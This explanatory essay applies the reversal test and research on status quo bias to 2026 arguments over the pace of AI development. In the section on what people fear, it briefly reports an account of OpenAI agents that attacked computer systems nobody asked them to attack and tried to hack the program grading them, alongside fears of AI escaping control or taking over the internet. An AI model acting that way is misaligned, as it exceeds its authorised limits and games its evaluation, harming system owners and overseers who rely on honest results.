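# The reversal test and status quo bias in judging AI slowdowns

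## Choices about AI speed and what status quo bias is

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Psychologists and economists have measured it since the 1980s, mostly in choices about investments, jobs and household goods. It may also affect opinions about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should develop. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Under their test, anyone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad should explain why its present value is better than nearby values. The test applies to people who want AI development to go neither slower nor faster.

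In 2026 the heads of AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and the US president all took public positions on the speed of AI development. Their positions are hard to compare unless the words used to describe speed have fixed meanings.

### Pace, and what people fear from it

"Pace" means how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems, the "frontier", improve on a stated measure. A slowdown is a lower pace, a pause is a pace of zero for a time, and an acceleration is a higher pace. Each is relative to a baseline, the situation an option is compared with. The baseline might be today's pace or the pace that would have happened anyway, and the two differ when progress is already speeding up.

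Whether AI development counts as slowed or paused also depends on the measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Each company would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the score does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Companies could therefore hold pretraining loss constant, which would be a pause on that measure, while their models kept getting better at real work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding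 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and where the computing power goes. These numbers describe the process that produces new systems and don't show how capable the systems are.

People who want a slower pace fear that AI systems might escape their developers' control, or that criminals might use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, before anyone has worked out the defences. People who want a faster pace, or at least no brake, fear that patients will die of diseases AI would have helped to cure and that a rival country may get the technology first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes both fears in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within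 five to ten years. He also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. If the cures really are on the way, delay leads to deaths at a fairly steady rate, whereas haste adds some chance of a disaster that nobody could undo.

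### The positions of 2026

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that was the mildest of the year's proposals and had the most signatures. The 1,171 employees who eventually signed it included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that this might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for a pause or slowdown now, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.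 Someone who thought the pace of July 2026 was exactly right could consistently have signed the statement, although some signatories went further in their personal comments. For instance, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race.

Amodei himself went further in September. "We must slow the pace", he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast and that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei had seen little value in a 2023 call for a pause because the models of that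 time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On his account, the right pace depends on what people can do with the time they gain, and it can change within three years.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, though he did not. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the lead of the man whose company was winning. This disagreement is about who sets the pace, and people can take either side of it whatever speed they prefer.

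On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that it can be developed safely. But he wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and outlined a law to do this. The law would include risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build the next generation of AI models. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones.

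The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the US could manage without losing. Lifland also estimated how much delay Amodei's proposals would produce. In the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period, which Anthropic had agreed to try as an experiment, delays the first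 by about two weeks and the second by about four. Holding back one pretraining run for six weeks adds only two or three days of delay. These are medians of very wide distributions, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but they suggest that a measure that sounds like a slowdown may change little.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety research needs. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a treaty. Amodei speaks of a year or two, and of choices that can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint seems fair, and it matters because a person's view of the best pace depends heavily on how long they think safety research needs.

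The other side opposed any slowdown, and its most powerful member was President Donald Trump. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), he saw the calls for more time as a threat to America's lead over China. But the two camps overlap. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to his resident evaluators, and some enthusiasts for speed favour pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao took as his motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, a slower pace this year helps AI development go faster later, so someone can favour slowing down now without wanting advanced AI to arrive later.

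### Doing harm, allowing harm, and baselines

Much of the argument about pausing AI development is about blame. If a government orders a pause and patients die who would otherwise have lived to see a cure, has the government killed them or failed to save them? Doing harm means causing it oneself, while allowing harm means failing to prevent harm that has another source. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the results are the same.

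*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) illustrates the difference with a pair of cases that psychologists put to experimental subjects in 1991. John, a tennis player, thinks he can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill, and he knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner before the match, John plans to recommend the house salad dressing, which contains cayenne. In one ending he recommends it. In the other, Lendl orders the dressing just before John can speak, and John says nothing. John's motive and the dressing are the same in both endings. Of 33 subjects, ten thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet, and most saw no moral difference. Philosophers still dispute whether the ten had noticed something real or made a mistake.

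In the dinner example, it is obvious what would have happened if John had stayed at home. The comparison is harder with AI because people disagree about the baseline. An example from Bostrom and Ord shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Credit card companies once lobbied hard for the difference between card and cash prices to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge". The prices are the same under either label, but a discount treats the card price as the baseline, so customers who pay cash gain something, while a surcharge treats the cash price as the baseline, so customers who pay by card lose something. The companies presumably expected people to mind a surcharge more than missing a discount.

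### What counts as status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". A firm that keeps its old software because new software would cost too much has a reason for its choice, so it is not biased. Merely ending up with the status quo is not bias either, since the status quo is sometimes the best option.

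The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). Their experiments used questionnaires given to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked students to choose among four investments for money inherited from a great-uncle. In the neutral version, the inheritance was in cash. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put a significant part of the money into one of the four investments, and the student could leave it there or move it with insignificant taxes and fees. Each student saw only one version. The table shows the share of students who chose each investment when it was already in place, when none was in place, and when a different one was in place.

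| Investment | Already in place | Neutral | Competing with the one in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment did best when the great-uncle had already bought it. The groups were small, though (nine students out of 19 make up that 47%), and only for municipal bonds was the gap between the first column and the last statistically significant. The case for the bias rests on the whole set of questions. Among the six questions with four options each, 17 of the 24 options had their highest share as the status quo and their lowest as an alternative to it. Pooling the data, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines. If *N* is the share that an option gets in a neutral choice, then

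share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × *N*

share as an alternative to the status quo = 0.83 × *N*

An option that half of people would pick when no option is the status quo gets about 59% when it is already in place. This advantage is larger for less popular options.

The speed of AI development is a matter of degree, so a question about dividing water resembles it more closely than a choice among investments does. The students played a water commissioner who had to divide a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They received figures on both sides' demand and learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought, which was 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet depending on the version. On average, they gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. Their answers rose with the earlier allocation, but a difference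 of 200,000 in the starting point moved the average by only about 47,000. The students were not obviously wrong to give the earlier allocation some weight, since a predecessor's decision is some evidence of what works.

The students had no money at stake, and many of the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Gilad Feldman's team at the University of Hong Kong, which specialises in repeating classic experiments on judgment, repeated the study with larger samples in *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021). The team calculated that the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. It registered its plans in advance, put two of the old questions to 311 Americans online, and a year later put those two and two more to a sample of 316. The bias reappeared in the choice among job offers from colleges, the choice of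 investments, and the division of a road safety budget, where it was strongest. It did not reliably reappear in the choice of colour for a new car.

The trouble and risk of changing may explain the exception. A buyer who changes the colour of a car on order pays nothing and knows exactly what will arrive. Changing jobs means moving house and finding new friends, and the new job may disappoint. The question mentioned none of this, but Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed it. If they did, part of what looks like bias is ordinary caution, and the same may be true of people who want to leave the pace of AI alone. In 2023 Feldman and a colleague, Yam, planned another replication, this time of a 2011 study on the status quo and defaults (a default is the option people get if they choose nothing). *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (2023)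 reports that reviewers approved the design before any data existed.

Bostrom and Ord describe similar evidence from outside the classroom, a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% wanted the better service at the higher price. The households were not randomly assigned to their groups, and those used to power cuts may have bought candles and a gas stove. Still, it would be odd if each group happened to have the service that suited it best.

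### Three neighbours of the bias

Several other tendencies make people stick with what they have, and they are easily mistaken for status quo bias. One is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave coffee mugs to one class of students and large Swiss chocolate bars to another, then offered each class a swap. Students only had to hold up a piece of paper to accept. In the first class 89% kept the mug, and in the second 90% kept the chocolate. When a third class chose freely between the two, 56% took the mug, so taste cannot explain the result.

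Bostrom and Ord do not count this as a clear case of status quo bias, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and it is not irrational to keep something one is fond of. They argue that this excuse does not carry over to ethics, where a person judging what would be best for everyone is supposed to do more than report a personal liking. Someone may be attached to the world as it was before advanced AI, and other people's attachments count among the consequences to weigh, but the attachment does not show that the present pace is best.

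Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, with both measured from some reference point. In a second experiment, Knetsch found that students who already had two chocolate bars valued them at $1.83 on average, while students who had been given two dollars valued the chocolate at $0.90. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the most famous demonstration of how a reference point can affect a choice. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group saw the same programmes described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance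 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the second programme.

Only the baseline had changed, from a world in which all 600 die (for "saved") to one in which nobody does (for "die"). Loss aversion can produce status quo bias because most changes bring both gains and losses, and people who measure from the status quo give the losses more weight. But the reference point need not be the status quo. People who have come to expect a cure within ten years may count a delay as a loss, even though no patient has the cure today.

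Omission bias is an unjustified preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Vaccination is the standard example. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron told subjects to imagine that flu would kill ten children in 10,000, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. They then asked subjects for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate a child. Vaccinating saves lives overall at any figure below ten, but most subjects gave figures well below nine. Those reluctant subjects averaged about five, so they would typically have refused a vaccine that killed six children even though the flu would kill ten. Their reluctance fell sharply when the experimenters said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway.

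In nearly all experiments on status quo bias, keeping things as they are requires no action, so the results might only show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), separated the two biases with stories in which a change happens unless someone acts to stop it. Their subjects then favoured the change. When keeping and changing both required action, the subjects showed no preference for keeping things as they were. When both options brought change, they still tended to prefer the one that required no action. This suggests that much of what had been called status quo bias was omission bias.

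Omission bias does not explain all of status quo bias. Schweitzer found a pull towards the status quo even when every option required action, and Baron and Ritov themselves found a status quo bias independent of omission bias in their 1994 experiments. Both effects seem to be real, and they usually push in the same direction.

For AI, omission bias and status quo bias may well push in opposite directions. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. If he is right, a government that does nothing will get a faster pace than that of 2026, and one that wanted to keep the 2026 pace would have to intervene. In Ritov and Baron's stories, too, change happens unless someone prevents it. A legislator who opposes any intervention might therefore have omission bias without being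 attached to the present pace, while one who wants to freeze the pace might have status quo bias and be willing to act.

None of these experiments was about AI, and an average result from a classroom doesn't show that any particular person is biased. Bostrom and Ord concede that irrationality is hard to prove, and they treat the research only as a reason to suspect bias. That suspicion raises two questions for anyone with a view on the speed of AI. Do they favour the present speed for some reason other than that it is the present one? And if a pause would lead to deaths, would the people who order it be doing harm or merely allowing it, and does the answer depend on which baseline is used?

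## The reversal test and the argument behind it

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about human enhancement. They imagined a medically safe and affordable genetic technology that raises intelligence, and asked whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Some writers thought they would not, because cleverer people might get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent more destructive weapons, and if only some people had the technology, they might oppress the rest. Others saw no benefit. Kean Birch, for instance, argued that if all parents chose more intelligent children, the benefit would cancel out because no child would end up ahead of any other.

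Bostrom and Ord replied by asking whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by some equally safe method. Most people who object to raising it would object to lowering it too. Together, these objections imply that the present level of human intelligence is better than the levels just above and just below it, and it is hard to see why that should be so. Birch's argument has a further difficulty. If intelligence matters only as an advantage over other people, lowering everyone's by the same amount would do no harm, which few people believe.

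In its general form, the reversal test applies to someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, it is up to them to "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

So there are two ways to pass, by welcoming the opposite change or by giving a good reason to keep things as they are. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he wants parents to remain "open to the unbidden". He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, and if so, he passes in the first way. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, did neither. It suggested that a very long life might be worth less to the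 person living it, and wondered whether people had already gone too far in extending life. It then denied both that it wanted shorter lives and that the present lifespan was ideal, and said no more about it. A short entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes a hypothetical person who opposes longer lives because they would make overpopulation harder to manage, a reason that, taken alone, also favours shorter lives.

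Another check for status quo bias reverses the starting point instead of the direction of the change. An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism site, gives the example of someone deciding whether to move to a new city. They could imagine that they already live there and ask whether they would move to the city where they actually live. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each applied this check to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which could give people any experiences they liked. They suspected that most people would refuse to plug in, but that most people already plugged in would refuse to leave. Later experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers broadly supported them. This check works for yes-or-no choices, whereas the reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down.

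### Why the present value is probably not the best one nearby

Bostrom and Ord explain their reasoning with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the quantity, such as average intelligence, and the vertical axis shows how good the consequences are for society. The curve has several peaks, and only these are local optima. Everywhere else the curve slopes, so a small change in one direction improves the consequences and a small change in the other worsens them. Someone who thinks that a small change in either direction would make things worse must believe that society is at a peak.

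A little calculus makes this precise. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of the consequences when the quantity is *x*, and let *V*′(*x*) be the slope of the curve at that point. If the curve is smooth, a small change *e* alters the value by about *e* times the slope:

*V*(*x* + *e*) − *V*(*x*) ≈ *e* × *V*′(*x*)

A small enough increase is an improvement if the slope is positive, and a small enough decrease is an improvement if it is negative. Small changes in both directions can make things worse only if the slope is exactly zero. Suppose *V*(*x*) = −(*x* − 7)², so the best value is 7, and society is at 5. The slope there is 4, so raising the quantity by 0.1 improves matters by about 0.4, and lowering it by 0.1 makes them worse by about the same amount.

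A zero slope at exactly the present value would be a remarkable coincidence, because a quantity can usually take many values and the curve levels off at only a few of them. This argument doesn't require knowing the curve's shape or which direction is uphill. But it does assume that the curve is smooth near the present value, and that nothing has steered the quantity towards a peak or fixed a peak at the present value. A good defence of the present value usually denies one of these assumptions.

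Bostrom and Ord mention the example of equality in a footnote. If someone has exactly the average level of welfare in their society, making them either better or worse off makes the society less equal. Their present welfare is therefore a local optimum for equality, and this is no coincidence.

The argument is weaker for large changes. In the example above, raising the quantity from 5 to 10 would make things worse because it goes too far past the peak. Lowering it from 5 to 0 would also make things worse, even though 5 is not the best value. For a curve of this shape, a change of size *e* makes things worse in both directions whenever the present value is less than *e*/2 from the peak. If society was equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 20, the chance of this is *e*/20, which is 0.5% for a change of 0.1 and 25% for a change of 5. Bostrom and Ord make the same point without the numbers.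 They argue that the test is less conclusive for large changes because a wide interval is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Someone who opposes both doubling and halving a quantity therefore has much less to explain than someone who opposes both a 1% rise and a 1% cut.

The test does not show that any particular change would be good. If the present value is not a local optimum, some small change would be an improvement, but that change could be an increase or a decrease. Bostrom and Ord favour raising intelligence because they also assume, like nearly everyone else, that lowering it would be bad. The test alone does not rule out the opposite conclusion, that people should be slightly less intelligent, though few would draw it.

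The test also does not show that a change is morally permissible. Bostrom and Ord set aside deontological constraints, which are moral limits on what people may do even to get good results. Someone who believes that parents have no right to design their children can oppose enhancement while agreeing that its consequences would be excellent. The test still applies to any part of their view that concerns consequences. For example, if they object that genetic engineering would give parents too much control over the next generation, one can ask whether parents should have less control than they do now.

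Bostrom and Ord seem too quick to infer that if people change their minds after taking the test, status quo bias affected their earlier judgment. People can also change their minds because a new question makes them notice a consideration they had overlooked, or simply because it confuses them. And those who fail to answer may have a good reason for their view that they can't put into words.

### Four ways to defend the present value

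Bostrom and Ord consider four general answers to their test. They accept that each can succeed for some quantities but argue that none succeeds for intelligence.

The first answer is evolutionary adaptation. The average human heart is probably about the right size for the average body, because natural selection would have worked against hearts that were much too large or too small. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who thinks that human hearts are the wrong size. The answer works less well for traits whose usefulness has changed. A taste for sugar helped people to survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries it now contributes to obesity and diabetes. Larger brains once had serious drawbacks, since they used a lot of energy and made childbirth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Evolution may also never have produced the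 best design, particularly if it required several mutations at once. Finally, natural selection favours traits that help people to pass on their genes, which may once have included a capacity for cruelty, and these traits do not always make anyone's life better.

The same kind of answer can work outside biology, wherever some process corrects mistakes. A shopkeeper has good reason to think that either raising or lowering her price would reduce her profit if she has tried many prices, but not if she has charged the same price since she opened.

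The second answer is transition costs. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American system of measurement, but replacing every road sign, tool and textbook might cost more than the improvement is worth. This answer works even if another value would be better than the present one, as long as moving to it costs too much. If each unit of change brings a benefit of 4 and costs 5 to make, it is better not to change. On the graph, subtracting a cost that grows with the distance moved can put a sharp corner at the present value, wherever that value is. The calculation with slopes then does not apply, because the curve is no longer smooth.

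Bostrom and Ord agree that transition costs would be a good enough reason not to make everyone four inches taller. People have built houses, vehicles and clothes for the present range of heights, and extra height would bring no obvious benefit. They think intelligence is different. Schools would have to change their curricula, but they often do that for trivial reasons, and people could invent new games if some became too easy. More importantly, the transition costs would occur only once, while the benefits would be permanent. For example, a benefit of 4 units a year would offset a one-time cost of 50 units in twelve and a half years.

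Birch (2008) responded to the test in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* by pointing to another kind of cost. He cited the economist Richard Layard, who argues that a loss affects people's happiness twice as much as a gain does. Suppose a change gives some people 5 units and takes 3 from others. If losses count double, the change reduces total happiness by 1. Since most changes in either direction take something from somebody, this would favour the present arrangement, whatever it was. Birch is right that such feelings matter, and Bostrom and Ord do count emotional reactions among the consequences. But they also cite evidence that people overestimate how long these reactions will last. If the distress fades and the benefits do not, the distress is another transition cost.

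Bostrom and Ord hoped that a two-stage version of their test would deal with transition costs. The philosopher Christian Weidemann criticised that version in a chapter of *Size Matters* (Ach and Weidemann, 2009), a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology. Whether or not that version works, people can weigh transition costs directly against the benefits of a change. But they must usually do so by rough judgment, and Bostrom and Ord worry that status quo bias affects such judgments. Someone who appeals to transition costs should therefore be able to say what they are and roughly how large they are.

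The third answer is that a change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord draw two possible curves, one solid and one dotted, and assume nobody knows which is correct. For a society partway up a slope, a small move might improve its position if the solid curve is right and damage it badly if the dotted one is. Suppose the move has a nine in ten chance of gaining 1 unit and a one in ten chance of losing 20. The expected change is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the society should not make the move.

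Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone does not justify rejecting a change, since results may turn out much better than expected as well as much worse. The possible losses must outweigh the possible gains once each is weighted by its probability. If raising a quantity slightly increases a danger, lowering it slightly should normally reduce that danger. Anyone who rejects both changes as too risky must therefore explain why the reduction would do harm of its own, or why any change at all is dangerous.

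To show how easily people miss the possible gains, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans with much smaller brains, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is less sure that the tribe should have gone ahead. He agrees that greater intelligence would probably have helped its members live longer, but sees no good reason to think it would have made them happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. The reversal test is also weakest for enormous changes like this one.

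Bostrom and Ord add that greater intelligence would reduce some risks, for instance by helping people stop pandemics. But intelligence does not make people less selfish, and selfish people might use it badly. Clarke considers the suggestion that people could also receive moral enhancements, but thinks biological ones are very unlikely to work.

The last of the four answers comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should count only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. If parents choose the embryo that will grow into the cleverer child, their choice does not make that child better off, because the child would not otherwise have existed. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create more intelligent people.

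Bostrom and Ord point out that people who already exist would benefit from a more capable younger generation, which might find new cures and support them better in old age. They also consider enhancing existing people. Nearly everyone agrees it would be foolish to eat lead paint to become less intelligent. If a small loss of intelligence is bad for the person who suffers it, then a small gain should be good for them, unless their present level happens to be ideal. An extreme enhancement might be different, since it could change someone so much that the original person would in effect cease to exist. But children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them.

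### Objections to the test itself

Clarke does not reject the test, but he argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of it and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks that they overlook one way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose. His complaint about the burden is fair, because in different places they ask for "some good reason", "a strong justification" and "a convincing argument" for thinking that the present value is a local optimum. These are very different standards. Almost anyone can offer some reason for the status quo, but hardly anyone can prove that a social quantity has exactly the right value. The argument from the curve supports a standard somewhere in between. A defender of the present value should give a reason why a peak there would be unsurprising, or why the disruption of moving would outweigh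 the benefit.

Clarke also observes that opponents of enhancement conflate the fear that successful enhancement would have bad side effects with the fear that an attempt at enhancement would go wrong. The distinction matters for the reversal test because only the first fear depends on how intelligent people are. If cleverer people would build worse weapons, it is reasonable to ask whether less intelligent people would be safer. But the fear that geneticists would botch the procedure applies equally to a procedure for lowering intelligence, so someone with this fear can consistently oppose both changes without believing that human intelligence is at its best level. Bostrom and Ord exclude the medical form of this fear by assuming that the technology is safe. Outside a thought experiment, a person may well doubt that those in charge can make a change competently.

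Birch objects that a rise and a fall can be bad for different reasons. Enhancement might threaten equality, while deliberately making people less intelligent would threaten justice. He thinks that Bostrom and Ord treat these as the same kind of harm by placing them on one scale. They do need some way to compare consequences overall, but so does anyone who says that both changes would make things worse overall. And having a different reason for disliking each direction does not show that the present value is right. Heat and cold make a room uncomfortable for different reasons, and the best temperature is somewhere in between, but the room may still be too cold now.

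If two goods can't be compared, it may be impossible to say whether a change that increases one and reduces the other is better or worse. That would be a reason to withhold judgment about the change, and an equally strong reason not to conclude that a change in either direction would make things worse.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose criticisms Clarke discusses, objected to the whole approach in 2007. He denied that a human being is a collection of quantities that someone could separately adjust to their best values, and he accused Bostrom and Ord of ignoring human history. Janhonen raises a similar worry in a short essay, *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023). He argues that psychological, social and natural variables are all connected, so a general caution about change may be wise even when nobody can justify it variable by variable.

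These connections make consequences harder to predict. A drug that improved memory might also make people more anxious, and a researcher who measured only memory would miss this. The argument from the curve can account for such effects if *V* measures the total result, including the anxiety. The slope of that total is still zero at only a few points, so the present value is still unlikely to be one of them. But the connections make it less certain whether raising or lowering the quantity would increase *V*.

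Nordmann also complained that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on people who doubt a speculative technology, whereas people who warn about global warming have to produce evidence. He compared this to creationists' argument that their doctrine deserves equal standing because biologists have no absolute proof of evolution. Clarke finds the comparison unconvincing because creationists are trying to avoid overwhelming evidence, and opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence on their side.

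A simpler reply to Nordmann is that the test applies only to people who claim that both changes would be bad. Someone who thinks the effects of enhancement are unknowable hasn't made that claim, so they don't need to give an explanation. They can keep asking enthusiasts for evidence, but they can't also say that enhancement would make the world worse.

Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that status quo bias may not be a particularly important cause of irrational decisions about new technology. He thinks it is at most one influence among many, and that "progress bias", his general name for whatever makes people unduly optimistic about science and technology, may be just as strong. He proposes a separate test to reduce progress bias. Bostrom and Ord had noticed that critics could accuse enthusiasts of favouring the new, but their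 reversal test can't detect this. A person who wants more of something and would hate to have less passes the test, even if they have no good reason for wanting more.

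## Whether opponents of slowing AI should favour speeding it up

Applied to the pace of AI development, the reversal test becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Slowing AI from its present pace would make the consequences worse on balance.
2. Speeding it up would also make them worse on balance.
3. So the present pace is a local optimum.
4. A quantity that could take many values is unlikely to be at a local optimum unless there is some special reason for it to be there.
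5. So anyone who accepts the first two claims owes a special reason for thinking that the present pace is best.

Someone who opposes slowing AI may accept only the first claim, and if they would welcome a faster pace, they have nothing to explain.

"Slowing AI" can mean either a lower pace or a particular way of achieving it, and people often confuse the two. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander summarised an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. One of them, David Manheim, said afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, because many opponents were objecting to something that supporters had not proposed. Another, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, predicted that a pause would create illegal laboratories, send the least safety-conscious researchers to countries that had not paused, and force safety researchers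 to get government approval for their work. These are effects of a ban, and hardly any of them would follow if a chip shortage lowered the pace by 5%. Belrose could therefore be right about all of them even if a slightly lower pace would be better.

The size of the change matters too, because someone who opposes both a complete pause and a doubling of the pace could still think the best pace is 20% lower or 30% higher than today's. Amodei, for example, rejects a pause but wants a slowdown. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects that once AI systems do all AI research, a leap as big as that from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will happen at least every 24 hours instead of every three to six months. Someone might dread that and still welcome a 10% increase. The argument works only against a person who rejects small changes in both directions.

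The fourth claim seems plausible for AI. The present pace results from the supply of chips, the money investors will risk and the rivalry between companies, and nobody chose it as the best pace for humanity. It also keeps changing. If Amodei is right that progress became drastically faster around the summer of 2026, then someone who thought the pace was right in both February and October approved of two very different paces. They may have had a reason, such as better safeguards, but it would be odd if the best pace had risen just when the actual pace did.

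### Why "slowing is bad" does not imply "speeding up is good"

Let *s* be the present pace and *C* the cost of making any change at all. With that cost included, the earlier slope formula gives, for a small change of size *e*,

net gain ≈ *e* × *V*′(*s*) − *C*

If the slope is positive and *C* is zero, a small slowdown does harm and an equally small acceleration does about as much good, so opponents of slowing AI should favour speeding it up. Otherwise they might not have to, because the present pace might be at a peak, the curve might be flat around it, or changing the pace might itself do too much harm.

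If the present pace of AI is the best one, and outcomes worsen smoothly on either side of it, then the harm from a small change in pace grows roughly with the square of the change. For example, if slowing AI by 10% would do 100 units of harm, slowing it by 1% would do only about 1. Someone who holds this view therefore can't also say that every small delay is a disaster. To claim both that the present pace is best and that every small delay is a disaster, they would have to believe that the harm from going faster begins abruptly at the present pace.

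Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) lists three standard objections to pausing AI, which have different implications for acceleration. One is that AI's potential is too great for us to pause. This suggests that faster progress is better. If cures are worth having a year sooner, they are presumably worth having two years sooner, so anyone who makes this objection should favour acceleration unless they think its dangers would outweigh the extra benefits.

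Another objection is that AI has too little potential for a pause to be necessary. This suggests a nearly flat curve. Someone who holds this view can dismiss both slowing AI and speeding it up as a waste of effort, but can't consistently claim that a slowdown would be a terrible loss.

The remaining objection is that coordination is too hard, which concerns *C*. Suppose a 10% slowdown would bring benefits worth 3 units, but getting companies and countries to comply would cost 5. The slowdown would not be worth attempting, even though a lower pace would be better. Speeding AI up would be worse still, since it would do harm and also cost something. A person can therefore oppose any policy to slow AI or speed it up without believing that the present pace is best.

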